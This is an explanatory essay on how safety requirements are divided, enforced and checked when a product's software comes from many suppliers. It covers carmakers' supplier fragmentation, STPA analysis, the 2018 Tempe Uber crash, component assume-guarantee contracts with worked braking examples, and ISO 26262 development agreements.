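# Safety requirements in products whose software comes from many suppliers

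## How one product comes to run software from many companies

A safety requirement specifies what a product must or must not do to avoid injuring people or causing comparable harm. Upholding one across a whole product is difficult when dozens of companies supply the software and each controls only its own part. In 2023, for example, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said on the Fully Charged podcast that about 150 companies had written the software in Ford's vehicles, and that Ford needed permission from one of them, the German supplier Bosch, to change the code that controls the seats.

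Farley traced the situation to purchasing. A car contains many small computers, called control modules or electronic control units. *The Software-Defined Car* (Schneier, 2023) quotes an article that dates the practice of giving each function its own computer to the first engine control units at the end of the 1970s; carmakers then added one for the antilock brakes, another for the cruise-control radar, and so on. Hogan explains in *Ten Times Bigger To Me* that in a traditional car the seat motor, climate system, wipers, power liftgate, interior lights and sound system all had separate units, and suppliers wrote the software.

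Separate modules suit a buyer like Ford, which could describe one narrow job, ask several suppliers to quote for it and take the best offer. Farley says in *Ford CEO Explains Why Legacy Automakers Take Forever to Issue OTA Updates* (Stumpf, 2023) that Ford "farmed out" the modules "because we could bid them against each other" (OTA means over the air, or by wireless download). The winning supplier built the hardware, wrote its code and kept the rights to that code, so Ford did not have to maintain it. Green Car Reports paraphrases Farley as putting the saving at about $500 per vehicle, but gives no calculation.

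The arrangement caused problems later, when Ford wanted to change the software. In the interview, which The Driven's *Legacy auto is failing* (2023) also transcribes, Farley said that even with a fast modem in the car and programmers able to write the code, the software was "actually their IP", meaning the supplier's intellectual property. He called the arrangement a "loose confederation of software providers".

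His numbers should be treated with caution. He used 150 for both the modules and the companies, though one company often supplies several modules, and the 150 programming languages he also mentioned cannot be literal. He first said that Bosch supplied the body control module and "someone else" the seats, then a moment later named Bosch as the owner of the seat software. He was also explaining why Ford meant to write its own software for its next electric cars, which gave him a reason to emphasize the problems with the old approach.

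Volkswagen described much the same pattern, so the pattern itself is not in doubt. Its cars had up to 70 control units with operating software from 200 suppliers, according to Elektroniknet's *Volkswagen with New Software Unit*. Christian Senger, then the Volkswagen board member in charge of vehicle software, told CarBuzz that the company bought hardware and software "in a package" and spent "huge sums" on troubleshooting. CarBuzz also quotes him as saying that Volkswagen did 60 percent of its software itself. But Volkswagen Group's announcement gives the share at the time as less than 10 percent, with 60 percent as the target for 2025, so the lower figure is safer for that period.

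A component is a part of the software that one supplier delivers and maintains as a unit, such as the code in the seat module. A supplier provides a component either to another supplier or to the integrator, the company that combines the components into the finished product. An interface is the boundary where two components exchange data or commands, together with the rules for that exchange. A product's software stack is all the layers of software it runs on, from device firmware to applications and AI models. Upstream means nearer to a component's origin and downstream means nearer to the finished product and its users, so Bosch is upstream of Ford.

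Robots have also come to combine software from many companies, though in a different way. VerWey (2026) writes in *Physical AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that robots have no standard bill of materials and that each company pursues its own combination of parts. NVIDIA and Google's parent Alphabet offer AI models for robots. Other vendors supply robot operating systems, simulation software and tools for managing training data. The startup Figure AI uses training systems on Microsoft's cloud for its humanoid robots. Some firms do more of the work themselves, such as the Chinese company UBTech, which VerWey lists as developing both models and robots.

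Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) complains in *Revolutionising the robotics ecosystem through enhanced modularity and interoperability* that proprietary systems do not communicate and that customers are locked in to one vendor. It notes that no modular standard has emerged in 70 years of robotics. It contrasts this with the desktop PC, whose owner can replace the power supply with another manufacturer's without reconfiguring anything. That works because the interface is public and the power supply's job is simple. A robot maker who swaps one vision system for another has no such interface to rely on, and may have to work out again what the arm will do with the new system's output.

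A chatbot can have as many suppliers as a robot. Suppose a pharmacy chain offers one that answers questions about medicines. A software firm wrote the application. The answers come from a general-purpose AI model, which its developer trained for many uses and others adapt to particular products. A third company runs the servers, a fourth sells the database of drug interactions, and a fifth may supply a filter that screens the answers. The pharmacy is the integrator, or shares that role with the software firm. The pharmacy can rewrite the instructions that accompany each customer's question, but it usually cannot alter the model, which the model's developer may replace with a newer version on its own schedule.

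### From a hazard to a component requirement

Engineers have a settled way of working with many components. They normally start by identifying hazards, which are situations that could cause harm, before anyone decides which module does what. For example, if the driver's seat slides backwards while the car is on the road, the driver may no longer reach the brake pedal. The engineers ask how badly the fault could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it would matter, and whether the driver could still recover. In the car industry, they use the standard ISO 26262 to turn the answers into a grade, which sets how rigorous the later work must be.

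Next they write a requirement for the whole car. For example, they might require that above 3 km/h the seat must not move by itself to a stored position, and that any such movement already under way must stop within 200 milliseconds of the car passing that speed.

No single module can satisfy this. The seat module controls the motor but does not measure the speed of the car, and the brake module measures wheel speed but has no hold on the seat. So the engineers divide the requirement. With invented but plausible numbers, the result could be:

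- The brake module sends a new speed value at least every 20 milliseconds, and marks the value as invalid if a sensor fails.
- The network in the car delivers each message within 30 milliseconds.
- The seat module stops the motor within 100 milliseconds of receiving a speed above 3 km/h or an invalid value. It does the same once 60 milliseconds have passed without any message.

The engineers can check the division by adding up the delays. In the ordinary case, the worst total is 20 + 30 + 100 = 150 milliseconds. If the messages stop, the last one may be 30 milliseconds old when it arrives, the seat module waits another 60, and the motor takes up to 100 to stop, for a worst total of 190. Both totals are under 200 milliseconds.

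What the seat supplier promises here is a guarantee. It depends on an assumption, something the component needs from its surroundings: that a speed value without an invalid mark is correct. The seat supplier cannot make that true. The brake supplier has to guarantee it, and somebody has to notice that the one company's assumption needs the other company's guarantee. (Some engineers write such pairs as formal contracts, which a computer can check against each other.)

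Testing goes back up the same path. Each supplier tests its own component on a bench with simulated signals. The integrator then connects the modules, checks the messages between them, and tests the complete car. At the top level, engineers also ask whether 3 km/h and 200 milliseconds were the right numbers and keep the pedal within reach. They usually draw the process as a V, with the requirements going down the left side and the tests coming up the right. They also record which component requirement serves which requirement above it, so that when a supplier changes its code, the integrator can find the requirements to recheck. These records and the test results go into the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use.

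### Three meanings of "end to end"

People who build software use "end to end" for several things, and confusing them makes the safety problem look easier than it is.

An end-to-end requirement covers every step from input to physical or practical effect, no matter who supplied the software for each step. The seat requirement is end-to-end because it covers every step from the turning wheel to the stopped motor, and those steps involve software from at least two suppliers.

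An end-to-end test runs every step. A test driver starts a seat movement, pulls away and measures when the motor stops. This is valuable evidence, partly because it uses the real interfaces rather than a simulation. But it covers only the occasions when someone ran it. The requirement also applies when a sensor fails on a cold morning with a weak battery, so a car can pass thousands of these tests and still violate the requirement.

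Developers train an end-to-end neural network to go from raw input to final output, for instance from camera images to steering commands, without separate programs for recognising objects and planning a path. Vision-language-action models for robots come close to this, taking camera images and a worded instruction and producing movement commands. VerWey counts Alphabet's among the earliest well-funded vision-language-action models. An end-to-end network removes some interfaces inside the product, so engineers can no longer set separate requirements for the parts those interfaces would have divided. The cameras, brakes and motor controllers may still run other companies' code, so an end-to-end requirement has to cover more of the product than the network does.

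### The argument in four premises

The reason to doubt that an end-to-end safety requirement is always achievable comes down to four premises.

1. Safety belongs to the whole product. A seat motor that runs by itself on a workbench takes nobody's foot off a brake pedal; the danger comes from the seat, the pedals and the speed of the car together. The management scholar John Paul MacDuffie describes the car as a heavy, fast-moving object in public space whose subsystems depend on one another, so that it is hard to split into modules and needs a capable integrator, whom society holds responsible. Some hazards do begin in a single part, such as a battery cell that catches fire. Even then the casing, the cooling and the charging software affect how likely the fire is and how far it spreads.

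2. A requirement on the whole must therefore be divided among its parts. No supplier can build or test a module against the sentence "the car must not injure anyone". It needs a statement about what its own component receives and sends. An integrator could try to avoid the division with a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks a component while the product is operating and can override it or stop the product. The monitor then becomes one more component, with a requirement of its own and a need for correct signals from the others.

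3. Some parts cannot be fully specified. The seat module follows rules that programmers wrote down. A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from training on data, and developers often choose training precisely because nobody knows how to write the rules. "Detect every pedestrian" looks like a requirement, but no engineer can list all the patterns of pixels that a pedestrian may produce. The developer of a general-purpose model has a further difficulty, since it does not know every product that other companies will make with the model.

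4. No company can see, check and change every part. Farley's story supports this directly only for changing: Ford knew what it wanted to do to the seat software and lacked the right to do it. Seeing and checking are separate matters, and a carmaker might obtain one by contract without the other. The suppliers have the reverse problem, because each knows its own code well and may know little about the car around it.

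A safety requirement is hard to write when the product contains parts that nobody can fully specify. Divided control makes the requirement hard to enforce, because the company that finds a fault may not be able to repair it. It also makes the requirement hard to check, because the evidence is spread across companies that do not show one another their code.

A safety requirement for the whole product can sometimes, but not always, be written, enforced and checked across all of its software. The seat requirement probably can be, even though it depends on at least two companies, because every component involved follows written rules, the delays can be added together, and stopping the motor is safe at any moment. The requirement that the pharmacy's chatbot must never recommend a dangerous dose is harder to write, enforce and check. What counts as dangerous depends on a patient whom the software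 cannot examine, users can ask an unlimited range of questions, and the pharmacy cannot repair the model if it finds a bad answer. The chatbot might still run for years without hurting anyone, but the pharmacy would have no good way of knowing this beforehand.

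## Why parts that each work can add up to an unsafe product

The first of the four premises is that safety and reliability are different, so a product made of reliable parts can still be unsafe. Engineers have often assumed otherwise. Reliability is the probability that a part or product will do what its specification requires, under stated conditions and for a stated time. Safety depends on whether anyone gets hurt, which can happen even when everything works as specified.

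Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor of aeronautics and engineering systems, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A reliability specialist with more than 30 years in the field quotes and accepts this claim in *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, but adds that the two still tend to go together.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a product that was reliable but unsafe. During a test on a Navy aircraft, the pilot aimed at the aircraft in front, as instructed, and tried to fire a dummy missile. But the weapons software was written to fire a better-placed missile if the chosen one was badly placed, which apparently nobody involved knew. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Nothing had broken, and the software would have done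 the same thing every time.

A lift with an oversensitive door sensor is the opposite case. It may stop at a floor several times a week and stay there with its doors open. This makes it unreliable, but doesn't put anyone at risk of falling down the shaft.

Whether a product is safe also depends on where people use it. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on the state's ferries move this way, so the devices disabled all the rental cars aboard, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers because safety depends on the setting. It considers software only as part of a specific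 function in a specific aircraft.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Aerospace engineers created the field of system safety in the 1950s for American intercontinental missiles, Leveson explains in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. Older methods of analysis divide a product into components, estimate how often each will fail, and combine the estimates. Combining measurements of parts works well for weight, because each part weighs the same alone as it does in the product. It also works reasonably well for parts that corrode or crack, because those failures are roughly random. Software does not wear out, and a program with a wrong instruction goes wrong whenever the same conditions recur, so a failure rate per hour describes it poorly.

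Leveson's central claim is that accidents can also arise from interactions among components that have all met their requirements. *System safety engineering* (2014), a discussion of her work, makes the stronger claim that technical failure rarely results from a single component failing. The first premise depends only on Leveson's weaker claim.

The most likely explanation for the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is an interaction of this kind. The software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs signalled that the lander had touched the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, well above the surface. Engineers expected this, but nobody put it into the software's requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running yet. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software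 therefore treated the unfolding of the legs as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres up.

A Tupolev aircraft landing in Moscow in 2012 had a similar problem. Its software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, until switches detected weight on the wheels. This was meant to stop the reversers from opening in flight, which is dangerous. But the touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches did not close. The pilots expected the reversers to open as they always had, and raised the engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers still blocked, the engines pushed the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

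Leveson and Thomas use "failure" narrowly, for a component that departs from its requirements, and part of their case rests on that usage. In the ordinary sense, software that cuts the engines at 40 metres has arguably failed. But the narrow sense matters between companies, because a supplier whose software meets every requirement in the contract has delivered what the integrator ordered. The software will pass its tests, and an inspector who compares it with its specification will find nothing wrong.

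Bloomfield and Rushby, who come from a different tradition of software assurance, reach a similar conclusion. They report that no modern aircraft accident has come from software failing to meet its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to the requirements themselves and cite the Boeing 737 crashes, in which the design did not deal with a fault in a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow. Their claim summarizes long experience and is not a count of cases. The 737 is a mixed example because a sensor did fail, but the people who wrote the requirements had also overlooked what the rest of the aircraft would do with the false reading.

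### STPA on an aircraft's brakes

If interactions between components can cause accidents, a list of how each component might fail will miss some of the dangers. Leveson's method for finding the rest is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst starts with the harm, identifies who or what controls the dangerous process, and works out when each command would be unsafe. A simplified version of the STPA handbook's example, an airliner's wheel brakes, shows the steps.

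The analysts start by naming the losses they want to prevent, in this case death or injury and damage to the aircraft. They then name the hazards, which must be states of the whole aircraft that the designers can do something about. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Brake failure is not a hazard in this sense, because it is only one possible cause of one. The aircraft could come too close to other objects if it slows too little after landing, or if it brakes during take-off after passing V1, the speed beyond which the crew must continue. The analysts reverse each of these to get a safety constraint. The aircraft must slow at a certain rate within a set number of seconds of landing, and it must not brake after V1 during take-off.

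The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram showing who commands what and which information comes back. The flight crew is at the top, the brake control unit (a computer) below it, and the wheel brakes at the bottom. The crew can press the pedals or arm the unit to brake automatically on landing. Information about wheel speed, weight on the wheels, throttle position and faults flows upwards. Sometimes the diagram alone exposes a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to one component with no way to resolve them.

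Then the analysts take each command in turn and ask how it could be unsafe. For the unit's automatic braking command there are four possibilities:

- The command is missing: the crew armed the unit, but it does not brake after landing.
- The command comes when it should not: the unit brakes after V1 during take-off.
- The command comes at the wrong time: the unit starts to brake several seconds after touchdown on a short runway.
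- The command lasts for the wrong time: the unit releases the brakes while the aircraft is still moving fast.

Each possibility becomes a constraint on the unit. The constraint for the missing command is that the unit must start braking within a set time of touchdown whenever the crew has armed it.

Finally, the analysts look for circumstances in which the unit would break its constraint even though nothing has failed. The unit infers from the weight switches that the aircraft has landed, but the Moscow landing shows that the switches may not close on touchdown. Wheel speed could be a second sign of landing, but tyres sliding over standing water may hardly turn, so a requirement to use wheel speed needs checking too. Analysts can treat people in the same way. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) gives the example of a pilot who raises the nose at low airspeed, wrongly believing that the engines will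 supply enough thrust.

Leveson and Thomas write that in many comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. They cite MIT's own workshops on the method for some of these comparisons, so independent trials would be stronger evidence. STPA also needs someone who can draw the whole control structure, including the parts that other companies supply.

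### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that was driving itself with Uber's software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had built the car, which came with automatic emergency braking. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added the automated driving system, which was still in development, and Velodyne had supplied the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

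The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The investigators also wrote a technical account, the *Vehicle Automation Report*, which notes that Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. They reconstructed the last seconds from its data:

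| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Output of Uber's system |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman. Class: vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects her. Class: unknown object, stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Class: vehicle, stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Class: vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Class switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
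| 2.6 | 44.6 | Class: bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Class: bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Class: unknown object, partly in the car's lane. Plan: steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Class: bicycle, fully in the car's path. Too late to steer around it; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Delay ends. Alarm sounds; plan: slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Operator takes the steering wheel |

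The system detected the woman more than five seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving across the road. It treated her instead as standing still or as traffic in the next lane. Uber's design also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators told the investigators that they met such people routinely.

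Uber deliberately built in the delay at 1.2 seconds because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the system did not brake for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the system braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

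Volvo's emergency braking might have acted sooner, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was on. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to set this up. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and because Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between braking commands from two sources.

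Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle. The emergency braking alone avoided her in 17 of them by slowing the car enough for her to get clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated braking also began at 43 to 44 mph, and the NTSB gives 43 mph as the top speed for the system's pedestrian function. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90. That car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The NTSB concluded that the standard car might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

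But the NTSB named the operator, rather than any of this, as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up about a second before the impact. If she had been watching the road, she would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react.

The investigators found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly, and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the video of its operators. The NTSB attributed these failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing causes the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired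 by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

The crash supports the first premise, but it is not a pure example, because one component had a weakness of its own. Uber's system could not recognise the woman. That weakness became deadly because Uber's braking rules relied on an attentive operator, Uber's management did little to keep her attentive, and the way the two companies' systems were combined had disabled the other brake.

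### Would one company have avoided it?

A single company that wrote both systems might still have failed to avoid the crash. The discarded positions, the missing rule for people crossing away from crosswalks, and the one-second delay were all weaknesses in Uber's own software, which Uber could have changed on its own. Uber did change them afterwards and simulated the crash with the new software. It reported that the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber was assessing its own product and already knew the details of the crash, but the result suggests that changes to its software alone could have prevented it.

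The conflicts with Volvo's system could also have arisen inside one company. Two radars on the same frequency interfere whoever makes them, and a brake module with no rule for competing commands has the same problem when the commands all come from one company's systems. One company might have found the conflicts earlier, and could have altered the brake module without negotiating. But Uber and Volvo solved both problems while remaining separate. By December 2018, when Uber resumed testing on public roads, it had moved its radars to another frequency, and the two companies had agreed which system would have priority in which circumstances. They therefore had a way to cooperate before the crash, but switching one system off was less work than making the two run together.

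### Properties that combine and properties that do not

A car runs software from dozens of companies, and on almost every journey the wipers, seats and brakes do not interfere with one another. When something does go wrong, a second safeguard usually catches it. The NTSB supports such layers of protection and criticised Uber for removing them. Cases like Tempe may therefore seem too unusual to support a general premise. Leveson and Thomas concede that analysing components separately still works for some properties, even in products full of software, under four conditions: the components operate independently, each behaves the same alone as in the product, no feedback loops connect them, and engineers can study the interactions two at a time.

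Separate memory meets these conditions well. A processor can block each program from writing outside its own region of memory. If the seat program cannot overwrite the wiper program's data, adding a third program under the same restriction does not change that. The integrator can rely on the separation without knowing what each supplier's program does, as long as the hardware and operating system enforce it correctly. Separation does not protect a program from a misleading message that another program sends it on purpose.

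A program that meets its deadlines when tested alone may miss them when it shares a processor. Suppose two programs each need 6 milliseconds of processor time in every 10. Each supplier tests its own program on an otherwise idle processor and finds 4 milliseconds to spare. If the integrator puts both on one processor, they need 12 milliseconds in every 10, so at least one will run late even though both suppliers' test results were correct. In the earlier seat example, the engineers could add up the delays only because each had a fixed limit, and the network's limit would no longer hold if another device flooded it with messages.

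Engineers can keep programs from disrupting each other's timing by reserving a slot for each program that no other program may use, though this leaves the processor idle when a program does not need its slot. Bloomfield and Rushby mention time-triggered designs as one way to make a product simple enough to model. Without such a design, a timing fix can cause trouble elsewhere, as it did when the Mars lander's programmers started the landing software early.

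No such general remedy exists for shared control of an actuator, a part such as a brake or a motor that produces a physical effect. Volvo's emergency braking might be safe in a car with a human driver, and an improved version of Uber's system might be safe in a car without Volvo's braking, but engineers would still have to decide what the brakes should do when the two systems disagree. If the brakes always obeyed whichever system braked harder, a false alarm in either one could stop the car abruptly in fast traffic. Always obeying Uber's system would make Volvo's useless just when it was needed. The priority that Uber and Volvo eventually agreed on depends on the circumstances, so engineers had to consider those circumstances for this pair of systems in this car.

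Redundant safeguards reduce this risk only to the extent that they fail independently. If two safeguards each miss one emergency in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same emergency about once in a million. If they always miss the same emergencies, both will miss one in 1,000, and the second safeguard provides no extra protection.

Leveson and Thomas describe a case involving aircraft batteries. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft's system for directing smoke out of the cabin needed power to move its valves, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that supplied the power.

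When the operator in Tempe switched on Uber's system, that turned off Volvo's emergency braking and left her with little to do except watch the road. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at watching automation for mistakes, and get worse as the mistakes become rarer. Neither the operator nor Volvo's emergency braking protected the woman who stepped into the car's path. An engineer who counted them as two separate protections would have missed that switching on Uber's system weakened both.

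## Dividing a safety requirement among suppliers

The second premise is that engineers have to divide a requirement on the whole product among its parts. Few engineers dispute this, but it is less certain that the product will meet the original requirement once every supplier has met the requirement for its own part.

*Using Contract-based Component Specifications for Virtual Integration Testing and Architecture Design* (Damm, Hungar and colleagues, 2011) reproduces a 2008 survey in which 63 percent of automotive respondents said that integration and testing had run late, and 44 percent said the same of application and middleware software. Damm and colleagues attribute the integration problems partly to combining subsystems from different suppliers, and propose that engineers write a precise contract for each component.

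### What a component contract contains

A contract in this sense is a pair (A, G), where A is the assumption and G the guarantee. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, a paper about a software tool for calculating with contracts, define both as sets of behaviours. A behaviour is one possible history of everything the engineers have chosen to describe, such as the moment each message leaves one component and the moment it reaches the next. A contains the histories in which the component gets what it needs. G contains those in which the component does what its supplier promised. A component M meets its contract if every history that M can produce, and that lies in A, also lies in G:

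M ∩ A ⊆ G

The supplier owes nothing outside A. If a camera supplier assumes daylight, a camera that misses a pedestrian at midnight still meets the contract.

One contract refines another if a component that meets the first can safely take the place of one that meets the second. This is the case when the new contract assumes no more and guarantees no less:

A_old ⊆ A_new and G_new ⊆ G_old

(The formula requires engineers to write each guarantee so that it also includes the histories in which the assumption fails.) *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) describes the same relation as weaker assumptions and stronger promises. A camera that also works at dusk and responds in 0.15 seconds can replace one that needs daylight and takes 0.20 seconds.

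Composition gives the contract for two connected components. With the guarantees in the same form, the rule is:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined guarantee is that both suppliers' guarantees hold. The surroundings must satisfy both suppliers' assumptions, except in histories where a component has already broken its guarantee. This exception allows one supplier's guarantee to satisfy another's assumption. Suppose the camera supplier guarantees accurate detections and the planner's supplier assumes them. An inaccurate detection then means that the camera has broken its contract, so the surroundings don't have to ensure that detections are accurate.

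If engineers have a contract for the whole product and contracts for some of its parts, they can also calculate the loosest contract for a missing part that still lets the product meet its contract. Incer and colleagues call this calculated contract the quotient.

For a product with n components, let E stand for the facts about its surroundings and R for the requirement on the whole. The engineers then have to show that:

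1. E and the guarantees of the other components make every component's assumption true.
2. G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ∧ E ⇒ R, meaning that all the guarantees and the facts about the surroundings together imply the requirement.

Damm and colleagues call this kind of check a virtual integration test, because the integrator can do it before anyone has built the components. Suppliers only have to provide evidence that their components meet their contracts, not reveal their code.

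One of their examples is a wheel brake that must apply force within 10 milliseconds of the pedal moving. They allow 5 milliseconds for the electronics and 5 for the hydraulics. The electronics contain a main unit and a backup, each of which may take 4 milliseconds to calculate a command. Switching to the backup may take 1 more, for a total of 5. This timing calculation depends on two stated assumptions: both units receive the same pedal signal, and at most one of the four parts inside the two units is faulty. If a single power failure could stop both units, the second assumption and the conclusion would both be wrong.

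### A car that meets every contract and hits a pedestrian

In this example, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) must stop for a pedestrian who comes into view 25 metres ahead. The car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. These numbers are invented but realistic.

The braking itself takes up v²/2a = 13.9²/(2 × 7) ≈ 13.8 metres. That leaves 11.2 metres, which the car covers in about 0.81 seconds. So the car has 0.81 seconds to detect the pedestrian, decide to brake and get the brakes working. The integrator divides this time among three suppliers:

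| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Daylight; nothing blocks the view | Sends a detection within 0.20 s of the pedestrian coming into view |
| Planner | The detections it receives are correct | Sends a braking command within 0.30 s of receiving a detection |
| Brakes | The road is dry and the tyres are sound | Slow the car at 7 m/s² within 0.25 s of receiving a command |

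The delays add up to 0.75 seconds. The car stops after 24.2 metres, 0.8 metres short of the pedestrian, so meeting the contracts is enough to meet the requirement.

Now the integrator adds a gateway from a fourth supplier. A gateway is a small computer that passes messages between the networks in a car, often after checking that they are genuine. The supplier guarantees that the gateway will forward every valid message within 0.15 seconds, and it does. The planner's command reaches the brakes up to 0.15 seconds later, so the total delay rises to 0.90 seconds. The car travels 12.5 metres before it starts to brake and has 12.5 metres left. Its speed when it reaches the pedestrian is √(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 12.5) ≈ 4.2 metres per second, or about 15 km/h.

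All four suppliers have met their contracts. The planner's supplier promised to send the command on time, and the brake supplier promised to act after receiving it. The integrator had added up the three delays as though messages arrived instantly, but no contract contained that assumption. Damm and colleagues say that their test relies on a description of how the components connect as well as on the contracts, and the gateway made that description wrong.

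Composition can make this mistake harder to notice. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) explains that the variables connecting two components help describe their interface, but should not appear in the combined contract the user receives. Leaving them out keeps the contract short. But the combined contract for the three original components would promise only full braking within 0.75 seconds, given daylight and a dry road, so the engineer who installs the gateway would find nothing in it about the message from the planner to the brakes.

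Once the integrator notices the gateway, the repair is simple. The quotient gives the gateway's maximum allowable delay, which is 0.81 − 0.75, or about 0.06 seconds. If the supplier cannot make the gateway that fast, the integrator can ask for a faster planner or limit the car to 48 km/h, a speed from which it can stop in time even with the gateway. The engineers went wrong because they checked a division that no longer matched the car, not because the requirement was impossible to divide.

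A test of the finished car might not expose the mistake. Suppose each component usually needs only half the time its contract allows. The total delay, including the gateway's, is then 0.45 seconds, and the car stops after about 20 metres. A test driver could repeat this all week without the car reaching the dummy. The collision happens when most of the delays approach their limits at once, perhaps in a crowded street where the camera has many people to track and the network is busy.

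The gateway may also be in only some cars, such as those with certain options. Steghöfer, Knauss and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that every variant of such a product has to be safe. They held a focus group with three experts from two carmakers and a medical device company, who described trouble keeping records that link a general requirement to all the variants below it. The group is too small to show how common the problem is, but an integrator with incomplete records could easily sell cars with the gateway after checking only cars without it.

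### Loops and spare time

In the braking example, information flows only from the camera to the brakes. But components often depend on each other, and this can defeat even the first of the two checks.

Suppose the planner's supplier promises to change the braking command gradually, as long as the brakes report the car's deceleration correctly. The brake supplier promises correct reports, as long as the command changes gradually. Each assumption matches the other supplier's guarantee, but the contracts still don't ensure the behavior the integrator wanted. If the command jumps and the report is wrong, both suppliers have met their contracts because each one's assumption was broken.

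In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026) study requirements that are already a list of demands on individual parts, which makes them easier to divide than a stopping distance. They prove that the contracts for individual parts guarantee the whole list if and only if two conditions hold. First, any part that satisfies its own demands must also satisfy what the other parts assume about it. Second, if engineers draw an arrow from each part to every part whose assumption it could violate, the arrows must never form a loop.

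Engineers can break a loop by making one of the promises unconditional, or by requiring each component to keep its guarantee for one time step longer than its assumption holds. Kanno and colleagues know of no method for building controllers with the second kind of guarantee that covers general requirements about behaviour over time. Pacti's algorithm for combining contracts avoids such loops by returning an error if two components supply each other's inputs and both contracts make assumptions about those inputs.

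Kanno and colleagues also describe a disadvantage of dividing a product into more parts. The designers of each part have to treat the other parts' behaviour as uncertain and prepare for every possibility, so their requirements become more cautious as the parts get smaller. In the braking example, the integrator has to count the full 0.30 seconds for the planner even if it rarely needs that long. A company that controlled both the camera and the planner could let the planner use whatever time the camera had saved.

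An integrator who had kept 0.20 seconds in reserve could have safely added the gateway. Reserves are a sensible protection against forgotten assumptions, but they require paying for a faster camera or accepting a slower car. A supplier that competes on price also has a reason to ask for as much of the 0.81 seconds as it can get.

### How ISO 26262 divides the work

ISO 26262, the standard carmakers use to grade hazards, also has rules for development that involves several companies. According to *Automotive Battery Pack Standards and Design Characteristics* (2025), the engineers send the supplier the safety requirements for a battery pack before design starts, and the supplier then reports how it has met them, using analyses and tests.

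The carmaker and the supplier write a development interface agreement that sets out who does what. They each name a person responsible for safety, and agree who will analyse which hazards and faults, what documents they will exchange, and how the supplier will report problems. In the braking example, the carmaker might analyse the danger to pedestrians, while the camera supplier analyses how the camera could fail and gives the carmaker the results. A supplier that buys parts from another company makes a similar agreement with that company.

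An agreement of this kind divides the work, whereas a contract (A, G) divides the product's behaviour. A carmaker could have a perfect agreement with each of the four suppliers and still forget to add the gateway's delay. Each agreement is also between a customer and its supplier. The gateway and brake suppliers have no agreement with each other, so they depend on the carmaker to notice that the gateway's delay affects the brakes.

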